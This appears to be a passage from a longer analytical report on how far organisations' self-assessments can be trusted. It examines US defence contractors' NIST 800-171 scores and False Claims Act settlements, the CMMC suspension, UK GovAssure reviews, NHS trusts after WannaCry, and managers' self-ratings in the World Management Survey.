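The score measures how fully a contractor meets NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on how much harm the gap could do.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Let only authorised people use the system; fix known flaws promptly |
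| 3 | 14 | Give staff only the access that their jobs require |
| 1 | 51 | Limit failed login attempts; escort visitors |

The remaining requirement, a written security plan, carries no points, but a contractor without one can't calculate a score. A contractor that had a plan but failed every other requirement would lose 313 points and score −203, the lowest possible.

Suppose a small machine shop meets all but five requirements:

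| What the shop lacks | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 5 |
| Prompt repair of known flaws | 5 |
| Access limited to what each job requires | 3 |
| A limit on failed logins | 1 |
| Escorts for visitors | 1 |
| **Score** | **110 − 15 = 95** |

The shop would have scored 105 with five one-point failures and 85 with five five-point failures. Because the formula is a weighted sum, a contractor that meets every requirement except repairing known flaws scores 105, the same as one with five trivial gaps.

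Most requirements have several parts, and a contractor has to satisfy all of them. Under CMMI a "largely" implemented practice counts as a pass, but here a contractor that has met most of a requirement loses all the points for it. The only exceptions are multi-factor authentication and encryption, where partial work reduces the loss from 5 points to 3. A little leniency can therefore raise the score a lot. A manager who invents nothing but is slightly too generous on 30 of the five-point requirements will overstate the score by 150 points.

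The Pentagon's rules assign "low" confidence to scores that contractors generate themselves. Scores from government assessors get "medium" or "high" confidence, depending on how thorough the assessment was.

### MORSECORP and LOGZONE

MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. It admitted these facts in the settlement.

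LOGZONE, a logistics firm in Huntsville, Alabama, that worked for the Navy, gave itself the maximum score of 110. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which has a specialist centre for assessing contractors' cybersecurity, gave it −170. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* says that the claims against LOGZONE are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

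LOGZONE scored itself in October 2021 and the government assessed it in February 2024, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement With Defense Contractor* (2026), which quotes the settlement agreement. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) also dates the self-score to October 2021. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the same two dates, which are 28 months apart, but puts the government's assessment "less than four months" after the company's own. The dates are almost certainly right and the "four months" a mistake.

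| | MORSECORP | LOGZONE |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 104 (January 2021) | 110 (October 2021) |
| Outside score | −142 (July 2022) | −170 (February 2024) |
| Who gave the outside score | A consultant | Government assessors |
| Difference | 246 points | 280 points |
| Time between the scores | 18 months | 28 months |
| Requirements unmet, by the outside score | At least 56 | At least 76 |

The last row follows from the scoring rule. LOGZONE had reported failing no requirements, but a score of −170 meant it had lost 280 points. The 58 requirements worth five or three points add up to only 262 points, so it must have failed at least 76 requirements, including at least 18 worth one point.

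Security that deteriorated after the self-assessment may explain part of the difference in each case, but not all of it. A company's security can deteriorate in 28 months, for instance if it changes its network or loses its only competent administrator, and a self-score that was accurate at first would then become false. But the Justice Department alleges that LOGZONE's failures began in May 2021, before it posted the 110, and MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023.

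Strict assessors are an even less likely explanation. In the SPICE trials, trained people in the same interview sometimes disagreed on half the practices in a process, but disagreement on at least 76 requirements, all in the same direction, is much larger. A single mistake could still change dozens of requirements from met to unmet, for example if a company scored only one well-protected part of its network and the assessors then examined all of it. The Justice Department's announcements do not break the scores down by requirement, so they don't show whether this happened.

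### Liability for a false score

Both settlements fall under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager can't escape liability by choosing not to find out. A company that loses at trial typically pays three times the government's loss, but LOGZONE settled for twice the loss. According to Arnold & Porter, LOGZONE had received $682,193 under the two contracts in the relevant period, so the settlement equalled about three quarters of that revenue.

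The Act also rewards whistleblowers. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that MORSECORP's own head of security sued the company. He received $851,000 of the $4.6 million. The people most likely to know that a score is wrong therefore have a strong reason to report it. None of the other schemes discussed so far has anything comparable. LOGZONE's case had no whistleblower and arose from the government's assessment.

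Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes MORSECORP's settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to re-evaluate and promptly update its score. That extends the risk to companies whose scores were honest when they posted them. It also makes an outside review useful but risky for a contractor, because once a consultant has reported a lower score, the company can hardly claim that it believed its old one.

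### Why the cases can't show how common exaggeration is

The two cases show that a contractor's own score can be wrong by about 250 points or more on a scale that spans 313 points. They are almost no evidence of how accurate the typical contractor's score is, because prosecutors don't pick companies at random. Arnold & Porter think the size of the difference probably drew the Justice Department's attention to LOGZONE. An employee is also more likely to sue over a perfect score that is obviously false than over a 95 that should have been an 80.

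The number of cases also doesn't show how common exaggerated scores are. LOGZONE's was the first publicly reported cybersecurity settlement of a fiscal year that had begun more than eight months earlier, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026). PreVeil, a security vendor, estimates that the defence industry has around 80,000 companies. If one in a thousand had exaggerated as much as LOGZONE, there would be 80 of them, more than enough to supply a case or two a year. Prosecutors with limited staff might settle no more cases than that even if half the companies had exaggerated as much.

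Nobody sues a contractor for underrating its own security, so even hundreds of settlements would not show whether self-scores are too high on average.

A fair estimate of the scores' accuracy would require government assessments of a random sample of contractors, each compared with the score the company had posted beforehand. The assessment centre obtains both scores whenever it visits a company that has already posted one. Neither the centre nor the Pentagon's inspector general seems to have published a summary of the differences. Readers of such a summary would also need to know how the centre chose the companies, because an average for contractors on the most sensitive programmes might not apply to a small machine shop.

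### Higher scores and less confidence

The best available figures on contractors in general come from a survey that Merrill Research conducted for CyberSheath, a company that sells security services to defence contractors. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* gives the results for two years.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score that contractors reported | +33 | +51 |
| Extremely or very confident that their score was accurate | 89% | 65% |
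| Completely prepared for certification | 1% | 1% |

The averages are surprisingly low. A contractor that reports +51 is admitting that it lost 59 points, which means it fails at least 12 requirements. Before 2025 the average was negative. MORSECORP and LOGZONE claimed far higher scores, 104 and 110 respectively. Many contractors are evidently willing to report bad scores, which is some evidence that they don't all simply claim 110. They may still be exaggerating, because a company that reports +51 may really be at −50.

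The 18-point rise could reflect real security improvements, more lenient self-scoring, a different mix of respondents or, in part, chance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 70 points and each survey had 100 respondents, the rise would be of borderline statistical significance. With the same number of respondents, sampling error alone would be very unlikely to produce the 24-percentage-point fall in confidence.

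Contractors' lower confidence is poor evidence that their scores have become less accurate, although Poireault (2026) comes close to that conclusion in his headline, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Contractors who had just studied the requirements in detail might both correct their scores and realise how easy it is to get them wrong. The 2026 scores would then be more accurate than those of 2025, when almost nine in ten respondents felt confident. Only an outside check could show whether accuracy rose or fell.

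CyberSheath also profits when contractors feel unsure and buy help. This doesn't make the figures false, but it may have affected the choice of questions and which answers the company publicised. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, covers a second survey from the same week, by another vendor, Kiteworks, and finds the overall picture consistent. His headline says confidence is rising, while Merrill's respondents became less confident, presumably because "confidence" covers more than one question. A contractor can become more confident of passing a future assessment while becoming less confident in the score it has already posted.

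### The certification programme

The Pentagon had planned to stop relying on contractors' own accounts of their security. In 2019 it established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors consistently before they won a contract, according to CSIAC's *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*. CMMC has three levels.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Who assesses it |
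|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information that is not for the public | The contractor |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | The contractor or a third-party assessor, depending on the contract |
| 3 | Sensitive information on the most important programmes | Government assessors, after a third-party assessment at level 2 |

Despite its name, the CMMC programme no longer grades maturity. The first version had five levels and assessed how firmly a company had built security into its routines, but the Pentagon dropped that assessment in 2021. A contractor's level now depends on the information it handles. A level 1 company may be better run than a level 2 company, so ranking suppliers by CMMC level would be a mistake.

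At level 2, the assessor scores the 110 requirements using the same points. A contractor with at least 88 points and only minor gaps gets a conditional pass and has 180 days to fix those gaps. The average contractor in the Merrill survey was 37 points short of 88. Because every company must eventually meet all the requirements, those with a final certificate all have essentially the same score. PreVeil says more than 100 of its customers have a perfect 110. A buyer can therefore use the certificate to check that a supplier has passed, but not to judge which of two certified suppliers is better.

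Third-party assessors also face commercial pressure, because the contractors they assess choose and pay them. Software suppliers chose and paid CMM appraisers in the same way, and some of those appraisers sold ratings. The scheme tries to limit this pressure by accrediting assessors and barring them from assessing companies they have advised. Its results are too recent to show how well these rules work.

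The rule that set up the programme took effect in December 2024, and in September 2025 the Pentagon published another rule to put the programme into contracts (Federal Register, 2025). Phase I began that November and relied mainly on self-assessments. Phase II was due to start on 10 November 2026 and would have required a third-party certificate for many level 2 contracts.

The programme may have had too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put their number at around 100 and quoted experts who thought thousands were needed. If all 80,000 companies in the industry needed a certificate every three years, each assessor would have to do about 270 assessments a year. Many companies only need level 1, so the real workload would be lower, but long waits and high fees seemed likely. Overworked assessors might also examine the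 evidence less carefully.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced a review of the whole programme and left the Phase I self-assessments in place. A memo summarised by the law blog Byte Back (2026) also instructed officials to remove third-party and government certification requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. At about the same time, the British government was moving its own departments the other way, from self-assessment to independent reviews.

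The main argument for the suspension was cost. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports government research suggesting that Phase II would drive many businesses out of defence work, and an estimated cost to small businesses of over $7 billion. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites Small Business Administration figures of about $593,800 per small firm with a third-party assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment.

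By these figures, about two thirds of the cost remains even if nobody checks the result. Most of that money pays for work such as improving software, writing documentation and training staff, which Pentagon contracts already require of firms that handle sensitive information. The suspension should therefore save a firm at most the other third, about $205,000. Firms that save much more than that are probably not doing the work they promised.

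Even the $205,000 figure is disputed. PreVeil puts the assessment itself at $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized firm, and attributes part of that cost to a rule requiring a three-person team for every assessment. PreVeil sells products for meeting the requirements, so it has an interest in making certification look affordable. The two figures may also cover different things, since preparing evidence for an outsider takes staff time that the assessor's fee doesn't include.

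Fear of prosecution may not be enough to keep contractors from inflating their scores. For a firm with contracts like LOGZONE's, full compliance would cost $388,600 by the official estimate, and a settlement like LOGZONE's would cost $507,144. If the firm cared only about money, it would expect to save by posting a false 110 unless it thought the chance of having to settle was above 77%. This calculation leaves out legal fees, lost future contracts and the damage from a cyberattack, all of which favour honesty, and most managers don't think this way. But the real chance of a settlement is probably far below 77%, so false scores are hard to deter with penalties alone. More frequent checks would help by raising the chance of detection.

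Supporters of third-party checks argue that the Pentagon has already seen self-assessment fail. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the review that nothing can replace third-party verification, though its own purpose depends on that being true. The LOGZONE case supports its argument up to a point, since the government's assessors found a gap that the company's own score had hidden. But MORSECORP's case shows that an outside assessment does little for the buyer if the company can keep the result to itself.

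SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports a different objection to CMMC from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who said the framework should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but it applies equally to self-assessments. LOGZONE's score of 110 was already 28 months old when the government tested it.

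The suspension also makes it harder to find out how accurate self-scores are. Under the original timetable, many companies would have posted a self-assessment in Phase I and then received an outside score in Phase II. The comparison would have been imperfect because companies would have fixed some gaps between the two assessments, but thousands of paired scores would still have been far more informative than two court settlements.

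### The position in December 2026

More than 1,100 responses had reached the Pentagon by early September, and Davies said over half of the respondents supported the pause. Many were presumably contractors that would have had to pay for the assessments, so this is better evidence of how unpopular the cost was than of whether the checks were worthwhile. The SBA Office of Advocacy notes that the Pentagon had also asked for ideas on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", which suggests that it was considering a lasting role for self-assessment. By late October the task force running the review had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

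In the meantime, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments against the same 110 requirements. Contractors that post false scores still face the same legal risk.

In *Rulemaking by Memo*, Rishikof (2026) argued in September that the suspension might not survive in court, because the Pentagon had used a memo to suspend what it had built up over more than five years. In December a Florida assessment firm sued over the suspension on similar grounds, claiming that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). The suspension was still in force at that point.

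## UK government departments and the move to independent cyber reviews

British government departments also used to assess their own cyber security. In 2018 the Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office unit that oversees security across government, set minimum cyber standards. Departments reported how well they met these standards in a yearly "security health check". No independent reviewer validated their answers, according to *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

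The Group used the answers to estimate that only 25% of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022. Like the US defence contractors that reported poor scores, many departments were evidently willing to admit failings. The true figure could still have been well below 25%, and the Group had no way to find out. Departments could also choose which further security standards to adopt and how they were evaluated, as the National Audit Office's *Cyber security and resilience* (2025) explains, so their results were hard to compare.

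### The five stages of GovAssure

In April 2023 the Group replaced the cyber part of the health check with GovAssure, a five-stage scheme. GovAssure covers individual IT systems that essential services depend on, rather than a department as a whole, as the health check had.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Context | The department describes its mission, its essential services, the threats it faces and how much risk it will accept. |
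| 2. Scope | The department identifies its critical systems and chooses which ones to assess. It agrees on a target for each with the Group, either "baseline" or the stricter "enhanced". |
| 3. Self-assessment | Staff rate each chosen system and collect evidence for their ratings. |
| 4. Independent review | An accredited outside assessor reviews the ratings and the evidence. |
| 5. Final assessment | The assessor issues a report with recommendations, and the Group and the department agree on an improvement plan. |

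The targets depend partly on how likely an attack is. This makes sense for security, but it makes meeting the target a poor basis for ranking departments, because a department that narrowly misses the enhanced target may be better protected than one that meets the baseline.

Departments have to pay for improvements from their own budgets, which gives them a reason to rate themselves generously. But a security team that wants more money from its managers has a reason to be harsh, and it isn't obvious in advance which motive will be stronger.

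### Two ratings side by side

The ratings follow the Cyber Assessment Framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. The version in use in 2025–26 has 39 outcomes, grouped under 14 principles. Staff rate each outcome "achieved", "not achieved" or, in some cases, "partially achieved".

GovAssure (2026) provides a model review report with invented data about a "Ministry of Ministries". These are three of its outcomes:

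| Outcome | Ministry's rating | Reviewer's rating | Baseline met, according to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | Achieved | Not achieved | No |
| Risk management process | Not achieved | Partially achieved | Yes |
| Backups | Achieved | Partially achieved | Yes |

The ministry overrated itself on roles and responsibilities and underrated itself on risk management. The reviewer rated it lower on backups than it had rated itself, but this did not change the result because the baseline requires only partial achievement there. The ministry believed it met the baseline on 36 of the 39 outcomes, while the reviewer found it met 34. The net difference of two came from four disagreements, three where the ministry was too generous and one where it was too harsh.

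The Government Cyber Unit's guidance for reviewers, *Stage 4* (2026), explains how they rate each outcome. Every outcome has a list of statements, some describing good practice and some bad. Reviewers read documents and talk to staff, then answer yes or no to each statement. An outcome normally counts as "achieved" only if the reviewer answers yes to every statement of full achievement and no to every statement of failure. Reviewers may depart from this rule if they explain why, for example because the department protects the system in another way. This flexibility probably makes individual ratings fairer, but it also gives two reviewers more room to disagree.

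Reviewers may also ask for a demonstration, such as a scan for security weaknesses, but they don't have to. The guidance tells reviewers to describe how deep their review went, so a careful reader can at least find out what kind of evidence a rating is based on.

Reviewers know the self-ratings in advance, like the assessors in the FDA's drug pilot, which probably makes the two sets of ratings more alike. The online form shows them how the department rated each outcome and which statements it selected. Reviewers have to explain in writing when they disagree with a selection, but usually not when they agree. They then discuss the report with the department and make any revisions needed for both sides to accept it. These discussions probably raise the ratings somewhat, as in the FDA's device appraisals.

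### The first 58 systems

In the first year, from April 2023 to July 2024, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems, and independent reviewers examined 58 of them. The National Audit Office reports that several basic controls were at low levels of maturity across departments, including knowing what equipment they had, monitoring systems for attacks and planning how to respond to them. In April 2024 the Group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

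None of this is evidence that departments overrated themselves. If a department reports meeting 15 of the 39 outcomes and its reviewer also finds 15, its security is poor but its self-assessment is accurate.

The National Audit Office states that departments "largely overestimated" their resilience, particularly those with lower maturity. It doesn't say by how much, or how many departments overrated or underrated themselves.

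The 58 systems were not a random sample. The Group required an outside review for every assessed system that belonged to a lead department (one responsible for other public bodies) or supported critical national infrastructure. Most organisations assessed between one and three systems, and the Group believes the 72 systems are a small proportion of the government's critical systems. The finding may not apply to smaller bodies, which might have fewer security specialists and rate themselves less accurately, or have simpler systems that are easier to rate.

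The scheme was also new. Departments were already using it while the Group was still writing guidance, and the Group gave them less support than it had planned. So some of the disagreement may have come from departments misunderstanding the framework, as staff at the global company described earlier misunderstood ITIL's terms. If so, the gap should shrink as departments gain experience, even if they remain just as optimistic.

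### What officials told Parliament

The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, told MPs on 10 March 2025 that "we were probably unrealistic in relying on self-assessment". He said he had expected departments' ratings to differ from the reviewers', but not by so much.

Bella Powell, the Group's cyber director, compared the old health checks with the GovAssure results, which were substantially worse. But she also pointed out that the old standard had required a much lower level of resilience. A department could have truthfully reported meeting the old standard in 2022 and failed the new one a year later, so the worse results don't show that anyone had exaggerated.

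Powell's comparison of departments' GovAssure self-assessments with outside reviews of the same systems is much better evidence. Both used the same standard, and the reviewers had the departments' own evidence. She told the committee that there was a gap between the two, and that it was wider for less mature organisations. Powell ran the scheme and had an interest in showing that its reviews were necessary, but Devine was surprised by the size of the gap, so it was probably not trivial. The National Audit Office's statement is based on the same GovAssure data, so it does not independently confirm the gap.

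The claim about less mature organisations needs more caution. EUROCONTROL had reported the same pattern among air traffic providers, and it is plausible that people who know little about security also fail to notice what they lack. But Powell counted an organisation as mature if its reviewer gave it a high score, which could produce the pattern by itself. For example, if four departments each claim 30 outcomes and actually meet 25, a strict reviewer might find 20 at two of them and a lenient reviewer 30 at the other two. The first two would then look less mature and appear to overrate themselves more, even though all four met and claimed the same number.

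| | Claimed | True | Reviewer's finding | Apparent overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two departments with the strict reviewer | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Two departments with the lenient reviewer | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 |

The departments with the strict reviewer look both less mature and worse at judging themselves, although all four are identical. The average overrating of 5 is still correct. Differences between reviewers could therefore explain why the gap varied with maturity, but they could explain the overall gap only if reviewers were too strict on average. The maximum score also limits overrating, because a department that truly meets 38 outcomes can't overstate its total by more than one.

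### The missing figures

No one seems to have published a figure comparing departments' ratings of themselves with their reviewers' ratings. The Cabinet Office's *GovAssure* page offers a report on the lessons of the first year only to people with a government e-mail address. The introduction to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (January 2026) repeated that the first year had found significant gaps, but did not say how far departments had overrated themselves. The plan also dropped the target of making all government organisations resilient to known forms of attack by 2030.

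The data must exist for the 58 systems in the first reviews. If those reviews covered the same 39 outcomes as the model report, they would have produced 2,262 pairs of ratings (58 × 39). Departments had submitted about 100 more assessments by March 2025. A minister's later written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity*, confirmed that a third year had begun.

Keeping individual reports secret makes sense because they would show an attacker where each department is weak. Totals carry little of that risk. The government could publish how many ratings reviewers lowered, raised and left unchanged across all systems without exposing any one system's weaknesses.

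Later years may be harder to compare with the first. The Government Security Group's *GovAssure newsletters and announcements* (2026) lists a peer review as an alternative to the independent review in 2025–26. If the peers come from other public bodies, they may know government systems better than an outside firm, but they may also be reluctant to embarrass colleagues. A smaller gap between departments' own ratings and the reviewers' ratings could then mean that departments had become more accurate or reviewers more lenient.

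### Old systems that departments still rate themselves

GovAssure leaves out "legacy" systems (outdated systems still in use) because many of the framework's controls don't apply to them. These systems are often the most vulnerable, since their makers may no longer fix security flaws. Departments rate the risks of these systems themselves, and central government officials check some of the answers. Joanna Davinson, then the government's interim chief digital officer, accepted an MP's description of this as a "halfway house".

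Departments may not have listed all their legacy systems. In March 2024, 27 departments reported at least 228. By January 2025 the number was 319, from 28 organisations, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. A 40% rise in ten months, from almost the same number of organisations, probably means that the first lists were incomplete, so even honest ratings of the 228 systems would have left out the others.

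### Hospitals before and after WannaCry

In England's National Health Service (NHS), outside checks of cyber security began before GovAssure. Trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, are responsible for their own security. On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locks computers and demands a ransom, hit organisations around the world. It locked staff at 34 of the 236 trusts out of their devices, and another 46 trusts reported disruption, often because they had shut down systems as a precaution.

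According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the NHS's technology agency, NHS Digital, had assessed 88 trusts on site before the WannaCry attack, and none had passed. The Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether trusts followed its security advice, and NHS Digital couldn't force a trust to fix the problems it found. Healthcare IT News' *Nearly a year since WannaCry and all 200 National Health Service trusts* reports that MPs later concluded officials had relied too heavily on trusts' self-assessments.

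The published figures don't establish that trusts had overrated themselves, although the results look like strong evidence of it. The National Audit Office's summary doesn't include the scores that the 88 trusts had given themselves. Trusts reported on themselves through the NHS's own Information Governance Toolkit, while the later on-site checks used Cyber Essentials Plus, a general certificate open to any British organisation. Computer Weekly's *Royal Holloway Man proposes fraud disposes* presents NHS Digital's use of this certificate, rather than an audit against the toolkit, as telling. An audit against the toolkit would have shown directly whether trusts' answers were true. A trust that passed the toolkit and failed the certificate might have exaggerated its answers, or the toolkit's questions might have been easier.

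The certificate was hard to get because a trust had to score 100%. Officials told MPs that this was a "high bar" and that trusts had not failed for lack of effort. But ITPro's *One year after WannaCry, zero NHS trusts pass cyber security assessment* quotes the MPs' reply that some trusts had failed solely because they had not installed security updates, the main reason the NHS had been vulnerable.

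The WannaCry attack can't show whether the on-site checks predicted real harm, because all 88 trusts failed and there were no passing trusts to compare them with. The harm also depended heavily on luck. A researcher stopped the attack that evening, and NHS England believes that two regions had most of the infected trusts because the attack reached them earlier in the day. The count of infections also depended partly on trusts' own reports. Some trusts listed as disrupted but not infected had a few infected devices and had not reported themselves as infected.

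Later checks produced more informative scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS Trusts Fail Government Cybersecurity Tests* reports a National Audit Office finding that only one of 204 trusts had passed, but that the average score had risen from an estimated 50% in 2017 to 63%. The pass rate had barely moved from zero although security had apparently improved a good deal, because even a trust that rose from 50% to 95% would still have failed.

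## Factory managers' ratings of their own firms

British departments and hospitals knew that officials would read the cyber scores they gave themselves. The factory managers in the World Management Survey rated their firms at the end of a telephone call, and nothing depended on their answers, so pressure to win a contract or pass an inspection can't explain any errors they made.

The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen started the survey with colleagues in the early 2000s to find out whether management explains why some firms produce much more than others with similar workers and machines. *Management and Productivity in the Private Sector* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 2017 the survey covered over 12,000 firms in 35 countries. That gives it far more outside ratings than any of the comparisons described so far.

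### Scoring managers without telling them

*The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team draws a random sample of firms with 50 to 5,000 workers. An interviewer, usually a business student, phones a plant manager, who is senior enough to know how the plant runs but close to the daily work. The call lasts about 45 minutes and covers 18 practices in monitoring, targets, and how the firm promotes and manages its staff. Each practice gets a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the firm's score is usually the simple average.

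To reduce bias, the interviewer tells the manager that the call is about day-to-day management but doesn't mention scores. The interviewer knows only the firm's name, telephone number and industry, so they can't mark a firm up for its high profits. The team gets the financial results separately, from sources such as company accounts.

The interviewer asks open questions. To find out how a firm tracks performance, the interviewer starts with "Could you please tell me about how you monitor your production process?", then asks which measures the manager uses and what a visitor to the factory could tell about each person's performance. The interviewer keeps asking for examples until one of the scores fits. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) gives the scoring grid for performance tracking, with an example of each kind of firm.

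| Score | How the firm tracks performance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The measures don't show directly whether the firm is meeting its goals, and staff track some processes not at all. | Eight months ago a manager thought output was too low. He had reports printed for a week, until it recovered, and has not asked for any since. |
| 3 | The firm formally tracks most key indicators, and senior managers oversee this. | Every product has a bar code that the firm follows through production, but workers never see the results. |
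| 5 | The firm tracks performance continuously and shares the results with all staff, using visual displays. | Screens at every production line show progress towards the day's target. The manager discusses the figures with workers daily and even has achievements stamped on the canteen napkins. |

Interviewers can also give a 2 or a 4, for which the grid has no description.

An open question doesn't show a plant manager which answer is right, unlike the 1987 questionnaire for defence contractors, where the right answer was always "yes". Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021), in *World Management Survey at 18*, add that outside scoring reduces the influence of a manager's mood, of cultural ideas about the right answer and of different readings of the same question. Such misreadings distorted the IT self-assessment in which staff confused an "incident" with a "problem".

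The team also records who did each interview, so it can adjust for strict and lenient interviewers. This adjustment works across countries only if the same interviewers score firms in more than one country. Interviewers therefore call firms both in their home country and in an English-speaking one, typically the US or UK. American firms score higher whatever the interviewer's nationality.

About half of the firms agreed to an interview, and these had performed no better than the firms that refused. This is an advantage over the FDA's programmes, whose volunteers had clean records.

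### Two interviews at the same firm

A second person listened in on almost three quarters of the interviews and scored the answers independently. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.887. A constant gap between two raters does not affect a correlation, but many different people listened in, so large differences in strictness among them would have lowered it.

The team also interviewed 222 firms twice, with a different interviewer and a different plant manager the second time, and the correlation fell to 0.51. This is a harder test than the SPICE trials, in which both assessors sat in the same interview.

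We can use these two figures to roughly break down the variation in interview scores if we treat each correlation as the share of variation that two ratings have in common.

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between firms that show up in both interviews | 51% |
| Different managers, plants and conversations (0.887 − 0.51) | 38% |
| Different scorers listening to the same conversation (1 − 0.887) | 11% |

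Some of the 38% reflects real differences rather than error, because the two managers ran different plants and one plant may have been better. But a single interview is weak evidence for a buyer choosing between two firms. If scores follow a bell curve, a second round of interviews would reverse the order of two randomly chosen firms about a third of the time.

### Managers who talk well

The interviewer may be scoring how well a manager talks about management rather than how well the firm is run. Bloom and colleagues raise this concern, and also that the grid may favour "Anglo-Saxon" practices. The repeat interviews partly address the first concern, because one manager's eloquence can't raise a colleague's score in a separate call. It therefore can't explain the 51% that the interviews share, though it could explain a good deal of the 38%.

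Another possibility is that some firms hire more articulate managers. Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues (2007), in *Management Practice & Productivity*, found that 84% of managers at the highest-scoring firms had a degree, against 54% at the lowest-scoring ones. The repeat interviews could not detect this effect, because two graduates from the same firm might both talk well.

Visiting the factory is a better check, and researchers have done so at least twice. Grous visited 23 British aerospace firms and interviewed up to three other people at each, including a shop-floor worker. The scores from the visits correlated at 0.89 with those from the telephone interviews, but Grous did both, so the first score may have influenced the second. In India, Accenture consultants rated textile factories on site, and their ratings correlated at only 0.40 with the interview scores. The p-value of 0.077 implies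 a sample of about 20 factories, which is too few to distinguish a strong relationship from a very weak one.

### Interview scores and productivity

Scores are also linked to firms' financial results, which a manager can't change by speaking well in an interview, so the link is further evidence that the interviews measure something real. A score one standard deviation higher is associated with about 15% higher total factor productivity, which is output beyond what a firm's workers, machines and other inputs account for. The relationship is similar across countries, which also weakens the objection about Anglo-Saxon practices.

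When Bloom and colleagues followed the same firms over time, an equal improvement in score went with only about 3% more output from the same inputs. The drop from 15% is probably due partly to random error, which makes up a larger share of a change in scores than of the scores themselves. Some of the 15% may also come from lasting differences between firms that the researchers could not measure and adjust for.

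A field experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai to help them adopt practices like those in the grid. The plants' scores rose by two standard deviations and their productivity rose by about 20%, or 10% per standard deviation. Profits rose by an average of $325,000 in the first year, while the consulting would have cost about $200,000 at market rates.

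The experiment compared 14 plants that received the consulting with 6 that did not, all in one industry. It supports the choice of practices, because adopting them made the plants more productive. It is much weaker evidence against the objection about talkers, since a plant can benefit from screens on the production line even if telephone interviewers are bad at finding out which plants have them.

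A high score does not mean good management everywhere, either. Rasul and Rogger used the method in the Nigerian civil service and looked at 4,721 projects, such as roads and dams. Organisations with higher scores were less likely to complete their projects. Rasul and Rogger think that close monitoring had undermined the officials' own motivation. The survey also leaves out strategy, pricing and innovation, because its designers did not feel able to say which practices in those areas are better on average.

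### What managers thought of their firms

At the end of the call, interviewers asked managers to rate the overall management of their firm from 1 to 10, with 5 as average. (The 2007 report describes a scale from 1 to 5.) Managers were asked to exclude themselves from the rating so that modesty would not affect it. They had also just spent most of an hour describing how their firm worked, which should have helped them rate it accurately.

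Bloom and colleagues found in 2007, in a study of more than 4,000 firms, that managers' ratings of their own firms were not well correlated with either the interview scores or business performance. This was true in every region, and in both well-managed and badly managed firms. In the larger data set, the ratings' correlation with labour productivity was 0.03, which is not statistically significant. They accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in productivity.

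Two of the 2007 report's four authors worked for McKinsey, a consultancy that had helped develop the interview and that benefits when managers believe they need an outside opinion. The later papers, written by academics, also report no connection between managers' self-ratings and performance.

A single question is a cruder measure than an average of 18 scores, but that can explain little of the low correlation. Even if three quarters of the variation in the self-ratings were random noise, removing it would raise the correlation only from 0.03 to 0.06.

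The vast majority of managers rated their firm above average. This is weaker evidence of systematic bias than it seems, because the question did not specify which firms to compare with and the survey excluded firms with fewer than 50 workers. A manager who had small workshops in mind may have been right.

The more serious problem is that the self-ratings rank firms almost at random. A buyer could correct the ratings if every manager exaggerated by the same amount, but a manager's 8 is hardly any evidence that the firm is better than one whose manager answered 6.

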